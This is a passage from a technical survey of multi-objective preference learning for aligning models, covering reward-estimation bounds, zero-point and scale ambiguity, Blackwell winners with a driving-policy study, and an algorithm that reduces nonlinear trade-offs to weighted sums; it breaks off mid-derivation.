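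With a difference of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a thousand labels would probably be unanimous. They probably would be with a difference of 12 too, and the learner could not then tell the two cases apart. The exponent therefore has to account for the largest possible difference in reward between two answers. Xiong and Singh's rewards lie between 0 and $B$, so the difference is at most $B$. Zhu and colleagues limit only the lengths of the coefficient and feature vectors, to $B$ and $L$ respectively, which allows a difference of $2LB$. Their lemma for pairs has $LB$ in the exponent, and their result for longer rankings has $2LB$, which is safer when nothing else limits the rewards.

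The lemma's bound is loose in this factor because it combines the flattest possible curvature with the noisiest possible labels. These cannot occur together, since the curvature is flattest when labels are nearly certain, and such labels hardly vary. Zhu and colleagues also calculate the variance of the estimate for large $n$, which implies an error of order $e^{B/2}\sqrt{d/n}$. This is much smaller than the lemma's bound but still exponential in $B$.

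Preference labels measure the size of an advantage least precisely when one answer is clearly better. With a single objective and no KL penalty, this imprecision does little harm. If labellers always prefer one answer, the learner should choose it whether its advantage is 10 or 12. With several objectives, the size matters because the learner has to weigh a gain in helpfulness against a loss in harmlessness.

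### Fitting several rewards at once

Repeating the fit for $m$ objectives requires $mn$ labels in total but only slightly loosens the bound. If we apply the lemma to each objective with failure probability $\delta/m$, all $m$ regions are valid together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the only change to the bound is that $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(m/\delta)$. For nine objectives and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 5.2, which is negligible compared with a $d$ in the hundreds.

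The learner can save labels if the rewards have something in common. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, estimate one reward for each of several parties, such as groups of stakeholders, and assume that all the coefficient vectors lie in an unknown subspace of dimension $k$, much smaller than $d$. The same mathematics applies if each objective takes the place of a party. Fitting all the rewards jointly then gives each one an error of order

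$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2 + \frac{d\,k^2\log d}{m} + \log\frac{m}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 2$ and $m = 100$, the bracket is about 290, compared with about 1,000 for separate fits, so joint fitting needs less than a third of the comparisons. With nine objectives, the bracket exceeds 3,000 and the bound for separate fits is better. In this example, joint fitting has the better bound only above about 28 rewards, so it is more useful for estimating rewards for many groups of people than for the handful of objectives on a typical labelling form.

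### Comparisons leave the zero point open

In the linear model, the missing zero point appears as a coefficient that the labels cannot determine. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so the first coefficient does not affect the likelihood. Chen and colleagues point out that the reward can even shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing the likelihood, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt.

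Such shifts don't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, but they can change which policy has the highest minimum reward across objectives. For example, if policies A, B and C have the reward vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4), the even mixture of A and B has the highest minimum. Adding 1 to every reward on the first objective changes no comparison, but it makes the second reward the lower one for every policy, so B becomes the best policy.

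Smaller shifts have intermediate effects. If the first objective's rewards rise by $s$, for $s$ between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, the policy with the highest minimum follows A with probability $0.5 - s/1.6$. As $s$ increases across this range, the best policy goes from A through every mixture of the two to B, and these are exactly the Pareto optimal policies in the example. Without a zero point, a learner using the minimum rule therefore can't narrow the choice beyond the Pareto optimal policies, even with unlimited comparisons.

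Adding the same constant to every objective does not affect how the minimum ranks policies, since it cannot change which reward is lowest. It can change the ranking under other nonlinear rules. With equal weights and $p$ tending to 0, the weighted $p$-norm is the geometric mean, which is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for C. After adding 1 to both objectives, the geometric means are about 1.45 for A and 1.40 for C, so A now ranks higher. As the constant grows, the geometric mean ranks policies increasingly like a plain average. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to all rewards to keep them positive. They state that different constants may lead to different best policies, and that all their guarantees depend on the one they fixed.

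### Fixing the zero with a baseline policy

To settle the zero point, Xiong and Singh allow only coefficient vectors that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\theta_i^\top\phi_i(x,y)\big] = b \qquad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a known baseline policy and $b$ is the same constant for all objectives. Imposing this condition needs no labels. The developer generates answers from the baseline and averages their features.

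Once every objective starts from the same level, the minimum rule has a simple meaning. Ignoring the KL penalty, it selects the policy whose smallest improvement over the baseline is largest:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{i}\,\big[S_i(\pi) - S_i(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})\big].$$

This is also the formula for the Pareto gap of the baseline. If the baseline is policy C, the best choice is the even mixture of A and B, which improves both objectives by 0.1. If the baseline is A or B, no policy improves both objectives, so the best choice is the baseline itself. A developer who normalises on the model already in use therefore gets the same trade-off back if that model is Pareto optimal.

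So the choice of baseline is partly a value judgement. Giving the baseline the same score on every objective treats it as equally satisfactory on all of them, and we cannot test that with comparisons. If a developer thinks the baseline is adequately helpful but dangerously careless, a lower constant for harmlessness would represent that view better than equal constants, and would at least make the judgement visible.

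A seemingly technical convention can involve the same judgement. Zhu and colleagues require the reward's coefficients to add up to zero so that the reward is unique. When each answer has its own coefficient, this sets the average reward over all listed answers to zero, so the baseline is a policy that picks uniformly from the list. Suppose a developer does this for both objectives and lists answers A, B and C. The averages on the two objectives are equal, so the minimum rule still selects the even mixture. If the list also contains an exact copy of A, the baseline becomes more helpful and less harmless, and the best mixture follows A 62.5% of the time. With only one objective, adding the copy would not affect the choice.

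For some objectives, an absolute label could set the zero point of the reward. *BeaverTails* separates responses that contain a listed harm from those that don't, and a developer could set zero harmlessness at that boundary. Someone still has to decide which harms to list, and helpfulness has no equally obvious boundary.

Xiong and Singh's condition fixes one number per objective, averaged over prompts, which is enough for the minimum of average rewards. A rule that takes the minimum for each answer before averaging would need a separate zero for every prompt, and the baseline would have to be equally satisfactory on each one. A baseline that handles everyday questions well and medical questions recklessly could meet the averaged condition without meeting the per-prompt one.

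### The unit is label noise

The Bradley–Terry model also sets the unit of each reward. Zhu and colleagues note that the formula can divide every reward by a temperature, which they set to 1. If people's choices on objective $i$ depend on $\big(g_i(x,y_1) - g_i(x,y_2)\big)/\tau_i$, where $g_i$ measures what is at stake and $\tau_i$ measures how noisy the labels are, then the fitted reward is $g_i/\tau_i$. An objective on which people agree readily has a small $\tau_i$, so its fitted reward has a larger scale.

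Suppose clearer guidelines halve the noise in the harmlessness labels. Every difference in estimated harmlessness then doubles, even though the answers and people's values haven't changed. With equal weights, A and B used to tie, but now B wins because it leads by 1.6 in harmlessness while A still leads by only 0.8 in helpfulness. The developer would have to raise the weight on helpfulness to two-thirds to restore the tie. Unlike a shift of the zero point, a change of unit can therefore change how weighted sums rank the answers.

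Better labels for harmlessness make a weighted sum favour harmlessness more, but they make the minimum favour it less. With C as the baseline, any mixture of A and B seems to improve harmlessness by twice as much as before, so maximising the minimum trades some harmlessness for more helpfulness. The best mixture follows A about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

This problem is minor with a single objective, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty strength $\beta$, which developers tune anyway. With several objectives, no single $\beta$ can correct for differences in their units. A baseline policy doesn't help, since it fixes only the level. Assigning rewards to a second policy would fix the unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale, but choosing those rewards would be another value judgement.

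Shi and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by stating their guarantees as probabilities of winning a comparison, which stay the same when the zero point shifts. But they have one ideal objective, so they never have to compare amounts across objectives.

### Which assumptions still stand

The lemma assumes known features, bounded rewards, independent labels and a true reward inside the model class. Recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions much more than others.

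The assumption that the features are known does not match practice well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on human rankings, using a reward model whose features could change during training. Zhu and colleagues instead hold the features fixed and fit only the last layer. Xiong and Singh call their own version of the assumption purely theoretical. Zhong and colleagues relax it in part, since their learner is given the features but has to discover which combinations of them matter. Shi and colleagues go further and allow a general class of reward functions, with linear ones as a special case.

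Bounded rewards remain a standard assumption, but the exponential dependence on the reward bound may be avoidable. A bandit method that Chen and colleagues credit to Li and Yan (2025) avoids it, though at a slower rate, by changing which answers labellers see. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the previous one, and the current policy also replaces the fixed baseline. The result does not cover offline data, where the pairs already exist.

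The independence assumption has changed the least. The labels within one objective must be independent given the pairs, so that errors average out. If one labeller judges all 1,000 pairs, that person's quirks affect every label, and the error may not shrink as the lemma predicts. Shi and colleagues let labellers' preferences drift with the history of learning but still assume that labels are independent given the pair. Zhu and colleagues cover one common kind of dependence, which arises from rankings. A ranking of four answers yields six dependent pairs, and their bound for fitting such pairs counts the ranking as one observation. The regions described above remain valid under dependence between objectives, so the same person may judge a pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

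The assumption that a true reward lies inside the model class can fail in two ways. First, labellers may depart from the reward the learner should estimate. Shi and colleagues allow a fixed total amount of departure, which appears in their regret bound. They also cite a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues for training a policy with a misspecified reward or preference model. Second, and more fundamentally, there may be no reward to estimate. If labellers tend to prefer a first answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no assignment of numbers to the answers can reproduce their choices. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues estimate the probability that each answer beats each of the others and choose a policy directly from those probabilities.

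## Choosing a winner without a reward model

A learner without a reward model can still count how often each alternative beats each of the others. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of several objectives using only these winning probabilities. Let $P_i(y,y')$ be the probability that a labeller prefers alternative $y$ to $y'$ on objective $i$. The theory requires only that $P_i(y,y') + P_i(y',y) = 1$, so preferences may run in a cycle. The $a$ alternatives can be answers to one prompt, ways of driving a car or whole language models.

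### The winner on a single objective

In a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors, paper beats rock in 75% of comparisons, scissors beat paper in 75% and rock beats scissors in 75%. Whichever item we choose, another item beats it 75% of the time. But if we pick one of the three at random, we win half the time against any opponent. Against rock, for example, our chances are 50% with rock, 75% with paper and 25% with scissors, which average 50%.

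A distribution that no opponent beats more than half the time is a von Neumann winner. Writing $P(\pi,\pi')$ for the probability that a draw from $\pi$ beats an independent draw from $\pi'$, the condition is

$$P(\pi^*, y) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every alternative } y.$$

A winner always exists if it can be a random strategy instead of a single alternative. Imagine a game in which two players each name an alternative and a labeller picks the better one. The players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each has a random strategy that wins at least half the time in expectation, whatever the other player does. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues proposed using this strategy as the winner in preference learning, because older definitions of a winner have flaws. A Condorcet winner, a single alternative that beats every other, may not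 exist. A Borda winner, the alternative with the highest average winning probability, can change when someone adds copies of an existing alternative.

### When a mixture beats both of its parts

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this solution with two self-driving policies, one tuned for comfort and one for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, which makes it the von Neumann winner between the two. But a majority prefers a third policy, half one and half the other, to both. If winning probabilities were linear in the mixture, this third policy would beat the fast policy 55% of the time and the comfortable one only 45% of the time.

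They explain that the comfortable policy is too slow and the fast one is too rough, while the mixture is acceptable in both respects. So linearity may hold for comfort and speed separately but fail for the overall comparison. They therefore ask for a comparison on each objective, assume linearity only within those comparisons, and then combine the objectives with a rule that need not be linear.

The numbers are invented, and linearity can fail only if people judge the mixture as a whole, for instance on a ride that switches between the two styles. If the car instead draws one policy at the start and the labeller judges that single ride, the mixture's chance of winning is by definition the average of its parts' chances, so it can't be higher than both. Someone who reads one answer from a chatbot is in this single-ride situation. The argument for separate objectives is stronger for a developer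 who compares two models on a hundred answers each, because the developer can judge each model as a whole.

### Approaching a target set

With several objectives, we want a distribution over answers that wins at least half the time on every objective against every opponent. Suppose we have two answers to a question about ibuprofen, a full one that always wins on helpfulness and a cautious one that always wins on harmlessness. A mixture that gives the full answer with probability $q$ wins on harmlessness against the cautious answer with probability $(1-q)/2$, which is $q/2$ below the target of $1/2$. It wins on helpfulness against the full answer with probability $q/2$, which is $(1-q)/2$ below the target. No $q$ removes both shortfalls, and $q = 1/2$ minimizes the larger one, at $1/4$.

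In 1956, David Blackwell studied games with vector payoffs and asked whether a player's average payoff over many rounds could approach a target set of acceptable payoff vectors, whatever the opponent did. He proved that it can if the target set is closed and convex and the player has, for every mixture the opponent might use, a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. The player does not need to know the opponent's mixture in advance. The ibuprofen game meets this condition because a player who knew the opponent's mixture could copy it and win half the time on each objective. Paxton (2026) describes the method in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. In each round, the player finds the point of the target set nearest to the average payoff so far, then plays the mixture that best moves the average towards that point against the worst-case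 opponent. The distance between the average and the set shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$. Xiong and Singh use the same idea to train a policy.

Someone who has to choose one policy now has no later rounds in which to make up a shortfall. Bhatia and colleagues therefore keep the target set but drop the repetition. Let $P(\pi,\pi')$ now stand for the vector of winning probabilities on the $m$ objectives, and let $W$ be the target set. The Blackwell winner $\pi^{B}$ is the distribution that minimises the worst-case distance to the target:

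$$v(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\,\min_{z \in W}\,\lVert P(\pi,\pi') - z\rVert, \qquad \pi^{B} \in \arg\min_{\pi} v(\pi).$$

Suppose the target in the ibuprofen game is at least one half on both objectives, and distance is measured by the largest shortfall. The Blackwell winner is then the even mixture, at distance 1/4 from the target. As with expected rewards, no weighted sum has the even mixture as its only winner. With the target $\{z : \sum_i w_i z_i \ge 1/2\}$, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner of the weighted sum, so the von Neumann winner is a special case of the Blackwell winner.

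Winning probabilities have a natural zero point, which rewards lack, because a probability of one half means a tie whatever the objective. Like fitted rewards, they depend on label noise, so clearer labeling guidelines can change the distance to a target.

The maximum over opponents also makes the result depend on which alternatives are listed. Adding a reckless but extremely helpful answer makes every helpfulness target harder to meet, even if nobody would deploy that answer.

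### What random comparisons can guarantee

Suppose each comparison concerns a random pair of alternatives and a random objective, and let $n$ be the total number of comparisons across all objectives. The learner records the share of wins for every pair and objective, treats these shares as the true probabilities, and computes the Blackwell winner $\hat\pi$. If the target set is convex, $v$ is a convex function, so standard optimisation methods can find its minimum.

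When distance is the largest shortfall, an error of at most $\eta$ in every share changes $v(\pi)$ by at most $\eta$ for any $\pi$. The learner can therefore overrate $\hat\pi$ by $\eta$ and underrate $\pi^{B}$ by $\eta$, which makes the gap at most $2\eta$. There are about $a^2m/2$ shares to estimate, so each rests on about $2n/(a^2m)$ labels and has an error of order $\sqrt{a^2m/n}$. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

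$$v(\hat\pi) - v(\pi^{B}) \;\le\; K\sqrt{\frac{a^2 m}{n}\,\log\frac{K a m}{\delta}}$$

for every convex target set, where $K$ is a universal constant. They require $n$ to exceed $K a^2 m\log(Kam/\delta)$, so that every pair has enough labels on every objective. If distance instead adds up the shortfalls on all objectives, the bound is $m$ times as large.

The number of labels needed grows linearly with $m$ because the labels are split among the objectives. Each objective receives about $n/m$ labels, and in terms of that number the bound is $\sqrt{a^2/(n/m)}$, with $m$ otherwise appearing only in the logarithm. If labellers answer all $m$ questions about every pair they see, the number of pairs they must read hardly grows with $m$. For long medical answers, where reading takes most of the time, answering nine questions about a pair may take little longer than answering one.

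The factor $a^2$ arises because, without a reward model, each pair of alternatives has its own probability, and how one answer fares against a second gives no information about how it fares against a third. The Bradley–Terry model, with one reward for each alternative, would have only $a-1$ unknowns per objective. For five candidate models the difference is small (10 pairs against 4 rewards), but for a thousand answers it is 499,500 against 999. The method is therefore much better suited to choosing among a few finished models than to training a language model on all the answers it might produce.

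Some problems are easier than this worst case. For versions of noisy rock, paper, scissors with $a$ items and one objective, Bhatia and colleagues show that the error falls to order $\sqrt{a/n}$ once $n$ is large, ignoring logarithms. The winning mixture gives every item equal probability, so errors in those probabilities tend to cancel.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For the target of at least one half on every objective, with $a \ge 4$, $m \ge 2$ and $n$ at least of order $a^4m$, every estimator has an expected gap of order $\sqrt{a^2m/n}$ on some problem. The proof uses two problems that differ only in how one pair compares on two objectives. A random comparison falls on that pair and one of those objectives with probability about $4/(a^2m)$, so the learner needs many labels to tell the problems apart. All other objectives are ties in both problems and make learning harder only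 by using up labels.

Because of the condition on $n$, the lower bound doesn't apply to sample sizes between $a^2m$ and $a^4m$, which are 200 and 20,000 for ten alternatives and two objectives. For other target sets with flat sides, the same rate holds if the set forces a trade-off between two objectives, but only beyond a sample size that depends on the set. All these lower bounds assume random comparisons, so a learner that chooses which pairs to compare might do better.

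### From an error bound to a regret bound

Bhatia and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap of one policy after passive data collection, but they do not bound regret. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, applies the standard explore-then-commit argument to their upper bound.

Define regret as $\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v(\pi_t) - v(\pi^{B})\big]$, with distance measured by the largest shortfall. Winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no round adds more than 1. For the first $N$ rounds, the learner collects one random comparison per round and may lose up to 1 each time. It then computes $\hat\pi$ and uses it for the remaining rounds. Up to constants and logarithms,

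$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\le\; N + T\sqrt{\frac{a^2m}{N}}.$$

A longer exploration phase raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal at $N = (a^2m)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\text{ of order }\; (a^2m)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Setting the failure probability of the error bound to $1/T$ adds at most 1 to the expected regret and introduces a factor of $T$ inside the logarithm. The sample-size condition then becomes roughly $T > a^2m$.

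With five alternatives and five objectives, $a^2m$ is 125. Over a million rounds, the learner explores for 50,000, and the regret bound is about 100,000, or 0.1 per round, before constants. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.46 per round, which is too weak to be useful. If labellers answer all the questions about each pair, the bound no longer depends on $m$ and is of order $a^{2/3}T^{2/3}$.

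Regret of order $T^{2/3}$ grows faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ common in this field, but the scheme is crude. It keeps comparing alternatives that have already lost badly and ignores all labels after round $N$. The result therefore shows that sublinear regret is possible without a reward model, but it is weak evidence about the best possible rate. For a single objective, research on "duelling bandits" since 2012 has produced adaptive algorithms that compete with Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winners.

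### Letting the learner choose its comparisons

Bhatia and colleagues leave active collection, in which the learner chooses what to compare, as an open question. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) let the learner choose, but they return to assuming a hidden reward for each objective. Bayesian optimisation is used when only a few trials are practical, such as when fitting a robotic exoskeleton to a patient's gait. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown functions and uses it to pick the next trial.

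Their algorithm, dueling scalarized Thompson sampling, draws random weights $w$ in each round. It also draws two plausible sets of reward functions from its current beliefs, and for each set it finds the alternative that maximises

$$\min_i\, w_i r_i(y) + \rho\sum_{i} w_i r_i(y),$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive constant. A person compares the two resulting alternatives on every objective, and the algorithm updates its beliefs. Because the weights change from round to round, the search covers different parts of the set of Pareto optimal alternatives. The aim is to find that whole set, so nobody has to name a target or a trade-off beforehand.

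The theorem assumes a finite list of alternatives, two alternatives per question, and an algorithm modified to replace one of the two with a fixed reference with some small probability. Under these conditions, the probability that the learner assigns to each alternative being Pareto optimal tends to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to estimate how many comparisons a patient would have to make. Astudillo and colleagues note that they provide no regret bound, and that none was known for this kind of sampling in Bayesian optimisation even with a single objective.

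Convergence in the limit is still worth proving because some reasonable methods lack it. Astudillo and colleagues show that an adaptation of qEHVI, an established method for observable objectives, can fail to converge. Their own algorithm did best overall in experiments on six test problems, including simulated driving and exoskeleton tasks. A version that used overall comparisons did consistently worse.

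In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) try to save labels in another way. They ask one question about each pair but let the labeller answer that the two options are incomparable, which suggests that the objectives conflict. They too assume a reward for each objective, and their guarantees for recovering those rewards become vacuous with more than three objectives. Asking about each objective separately requires more labels, but it avoids having to infer which objective determined an answer.

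### Five driving policies and two target sets

Bhatia and colleagues tested Blackwell winners on simulated cars. They programmed five policies: one that drove slowly in the right-hand lane, one that drove fast in the left-hand lane, a conservative one, one that steered towards other cars and obstacles, and an opportunistic one that moved ahead of other cars. Fifty online participants compared all ten pairs and said which car in each was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they would choose for their own journey.

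The conservative policy won the overall comparison. It also won under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried, including the average of the participants' own importance ratings. The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting any data:

| | Threshold target | Combined-safety target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of wins | 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness, 30% on the other three | 25% on each objective |
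| Further condition | None | Shares for aggressiveness and collision risk add up to at least 90% |
| Blackwell winner | All five policies, none above 31% | 65% opportunistic, 31% conservative, 4% others |
| Share preferring it overall to the conservative policy | 29% | 66% |

The last row comes from a second round with 41 participants. For the combined-safety winner, 27 of them preferred the mixture (one-sided $p = 0.0298$). The researchers tested two mixtures and needed only one to succeed, so a simple correction doubles the p-value to about 0.06. This is suggestive evidence that a Blackwell winner can beat the overall winner, but the threshold winner clearly lost, so being a Blackwell winner does not guarantee beating the overall winner.

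The published first-round shares help explain why the two targets performed so differently. The opportunistic policy met the threshold target by itself against every opponent, and so did the five-way mixture, according to the linear calculation. The target was too easy to distinguish them. Both were at distance zero, so the definition left the choice between them to the optimisation software. But in the second round, 61% of participants preferred the opportunistic policy to the mixture.

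The combined-safety target allowed a much narrower range of mixtures. A mixture of only the opportunistic and conservative policies needs at least 29% of the conservative policy to reach 90% against that policy. It can have no more than 33% of the conservative policy if it is to win 25% of quickness comparisons against the fast policy. The actual winner had 31%.

The result is less precise than it looks. With about 50 participants, each share has a standard error of around 0.07, and the opportunistic policy alone missed the 90% condition by only 0.04, so repeating the first round could easily have produced a different mixture. The upper limit also comes from a comparison with the fast policy, which lost to the conservative one by 70% to 30% overall.

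Apart from the problem with the choice of target, the results also differed from what linearity predicts. Under linearity, the threshold winner should have beaten the conservative policy in 44% of comparisons on aggressiveness, but it did so in 22%, below the 30% that its target required. For the combined-safety winner, the prediction was 45% and the result was 66%. The participants differed between rounds, which may account for some of the discrepancy. But the cars also redrew their policy every 18 time steps, so people watched one car change its driving style, and a car that switches among five styles may well look more erratic than a car that keeps to any one of them.

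A developer who uses this method should therefore show the finished mixture to labellers before trusting it, and should expect to revise the target. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether the choice of target can be automated. Their error bound doesn't help with choosing a target, since it holds equally for every convex target set, including one whose winner people dislike.

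## Reducing a nonlinear trade-off to a sequence of weighted sums

A language model can produce too many answers to compare in pairs, so Xiong and Singh return to fitted rewards and a target set of expected reward vectors when training one. Their algorithm looks for the policy closest to that set by solving a long sequence of weighted-sum problems, each with new weights.

### Why weighted sums are easy

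For a single reward $r$, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. When the reward is a weighted sum, that factor splits into one factor per objective:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{m} e^{w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the best policy for objective $i$ alone, and $\propto$ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. The second step works because the weights add up to one, so the powers of the reference policy multiply to give the reference policy itself.

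In the ibuprofen example, the full answer has rewards of (3, 1) for helpfulness and harmlessness, the cautious answer has (2, 3), $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The best policy for helpfulness gives the full answer 73% of the time, and the best policy for harmlessness gives it 12% of the time. Combining the two policies with equal weights gives the full answer $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.12} \approx 0.30$ and the cautious one $\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.88} \approx 0.49$. After rescaling, these are 38% and 62%, the same as if we had trained on the average of the two rewards.

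Xiong and Singh credit this solution to *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment* (2024), which combines trained models as they generate text so that a developer can quickly try different weights. The formula applies to whole answers, but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Combining the models token by token only approximates the best policy, because it rescales the probabilities at every step instead of once at the end.

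The formula fails when the rule is nonlinear. Suppose the rule is the minimum and applies to each answer's rewards separately. The full answer then scores 1 and the cautious one 2, so the best policy gives the full answer 27% of the time. If we add 3 to every harmlessness reward, the scores become 3 and 2, and the best policy gives the full answer 73% of the time. But the single-objective policies stay the same, because each depends only on differences in reward, so no formula that uses only those policies can be right in both cases.

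If the rule applies to expected rewards instead, the best policy $\pi^*$ is still a weighted product whenever $\beta > 0$. Small changes to the policy near $\pi^*$ affect $f(S(\pi))$ almost exactly as they would affect a weighted sum of the expected rewards, where each weight is the rate at which $f$ rises with that reward. These rates depend on $S(\pi^*)$, which we only know after solving the problem, so the algorithm has to find the weights as it runs.

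### One round of the algorithm

Let $\bar S_t$ be the average of the reward vectors of the first $t$ policies. The algorithm finds the point $z_t$ of the target set $W$ closest to this average. The gap $z_t - \bar S_t$ shows how much the average lacks on each objective, and after rescaling it becomes the next round's weights:

$$\omega_{t+1,i} = \frac{z_{t,i}-\bar S_{t,i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}(z_{t,k}-\bar S_{t,k})}, \qquad \pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{m}\omega_{t+1,i}\,S_i(\pi).$$

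Raising any entry of an acceptable vector leaves it acceptable, so the closest acceptable point is never below the average on any objective, and the weights are therefore never negative. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture $\tilde\pi$, which picks one of the $T$ policies uniformly at random.

For the minimum rule, finding $z_t$ means raising every entry below the threshold $c$ to $c$. For other values of $p$, it means solving a small optimisation problem with one variable per objective, and the resulting weights are proportional to $w_i z_{t,i}^{\,p-1}$. When $p = 1$, these are the developer's weights $w_i$ in every round, so the method reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. When $p = -1$ and the developer's weights are equal, an objective with half the reward of another gets four times the weight.

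Consider policies A, B and C, with reward vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4), no KL penalty, and a target of at least 0.5 on both objectives. The algorithm starts from A:

| Round | Policy used | Average so far | Distance of average from target | Next weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.4 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none |
| 3 | A | (0.63, 0.37) | 0.13 | (0, 1) |
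| 4 | B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none |
| 5 | A | (0.58, 0.42) | 0.08 | (0, 1) |

After round 1, the average falls short only on harmlessness, so harmlessness gets all the weight and B has the highest weighted sum. After rounds 2 and 4, the average is in the target set, so there is no gap from which to compute weights. The table assumes the algorithm then returns to A, though a developer could equally well stop. In odd rounds, the average is $0.4/t$ from the target set, while each policy used stays 0.4 from it.

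The amount of computation in each round depends on the version. According to Xiong and Singh's comparison of methods, the versions with theoretical guarantees require training in each round but no explicit reward model. They can use direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to comparisons without first fitting a reward. The practical version uses explicit reward models to compute the averages and takes each round's policy from the weighted-product formula. After training one policy per objective, the developer can run thousands of rounds without further training and store each policy in the mixture as a list of $m$ weights.

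### Why the average approaches the target

Suppose for now that the learner knows the true rewards. Let $D_t$ be the distance from $\bar S_t$ to the target set, and let $D^* = D(\pi^*)$ be the smallest distance that any policy can achieve. Adding a policy moves the average by a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards that policy's reward vector. Since $z_t$ is in the target set, the new distance is at most the distance from the new average to $z_t$. Squaring this and multiplying by $(t+1)^2$ gives

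$$(t+1)^2 D_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 D_t^2 \;+\; 2t\,\langle \bar S_t - z_t,\; S(\pi_{t+1}) - z_t\rangle \;+\; R^2,$$

where $R$ limits how far any policy's reward vector can be from $z_t$. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, then $R$ is of order $\sqrt{m}\,B$.

The choice of policy matters through the inner product in the middle. Because the target set is convex, the plane through $z_t$ at right angles to the gap separates the set from the average. The best policy $\pi^*$ is within $D^*$ of the set, so it falls short of this plane by at most $D^*$. The algorithm chose $\pi_{t+1}$ to go as far as possible in the direction of the gap, so it falls short by no more than $\pi^*$ does. The inner product is therefore at most $D_t D^*$.

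If some policy meets the target, $D^*$ is zero and the middle term cannot be positive. Then $t^2D_t^2$ grows by at most $R^2$ per round, so it is at most $tR^2$ after $t$ rounds, and $D_t \le R/\sqrt{t}$. If no policy meets the target, induction on the same inequality gives

$$D_T \;\le\; D^* + \frac{R}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The argument fails for target sets that are not convex. For example, suppose a developer accepts any policy that scores at least 0.9 on at least one objective. A and B both qualify, but their average is 0.4 from the nearest acceptable vector. Restricting the weighted $p$-norm to $p \le 1$ avoids this problem because it makes the target sets convex.

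The bound for the average vector also holds for the mixture. The two have the same rewards without a KL penalty, and with the penalty the mixture does at least as well, because KL divergence is convex.

This is Blackwell's method without the opponent. A policy's expected reward vector is fixed, so the learner only has to find the best policy in the direction it needs. Paxton points out that Blackwell's guarantee assumes exact best responses, while the neural networks developers train may not find the best policy. If every trained policy comes within $\eta$ of the best achievable progress along the gap, the same argument gives a bound of $D^* + \eta + R/\sqrt{T}$, but neural network training doesn't guarantee that $\eta$ is small.

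### What the stored comparisons have to cover

The learner has only $n$ stored comparisons for each objective. A policy that maximises estimated rewards will favour answers whose rewards are overestimated. Xiong and Singh therefore use cautious estimates, which are the worst values consistent with the data.

The following version of the argument applies this caution to each objective separately. Let $\Theta_i$ be the set of coefficient vectors that lie in the confidence region for objective $i$ and give the baseline policy its agreed score. The cautious value of a policy on that objective is its lowest expected reward over $\Theta_i$, minus the KL penalty. Each round maximises a weighted sum of these cautious values. By the minimax theorem, the resulting policy is also optimal for a particular set of rewards within the regions, so the weighted-product formula still applies.

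When the regions contain the true coefficients, cautious values never exceed true ones. If the mixture is close to the target according to the cautious values, it is therefore at least as close in reality. The only cost of caution is that it may undervalue the best policy. Let $\rho_n$ be the radius of the confidence regions, which is of order $e^{B}\sqrt{(d+\log(m/\delta))/n}$. Caution undervalues $\pi^*$ on objective $i$ by at most $2\rho_n\kappa_i$, where

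$$\kappa_i = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[\phi_i]\big\rVert_{(\Sigma_i+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

measures how badly the stored pairs cover the difference between the best policy and the baseline. Putting this error into the recursion gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

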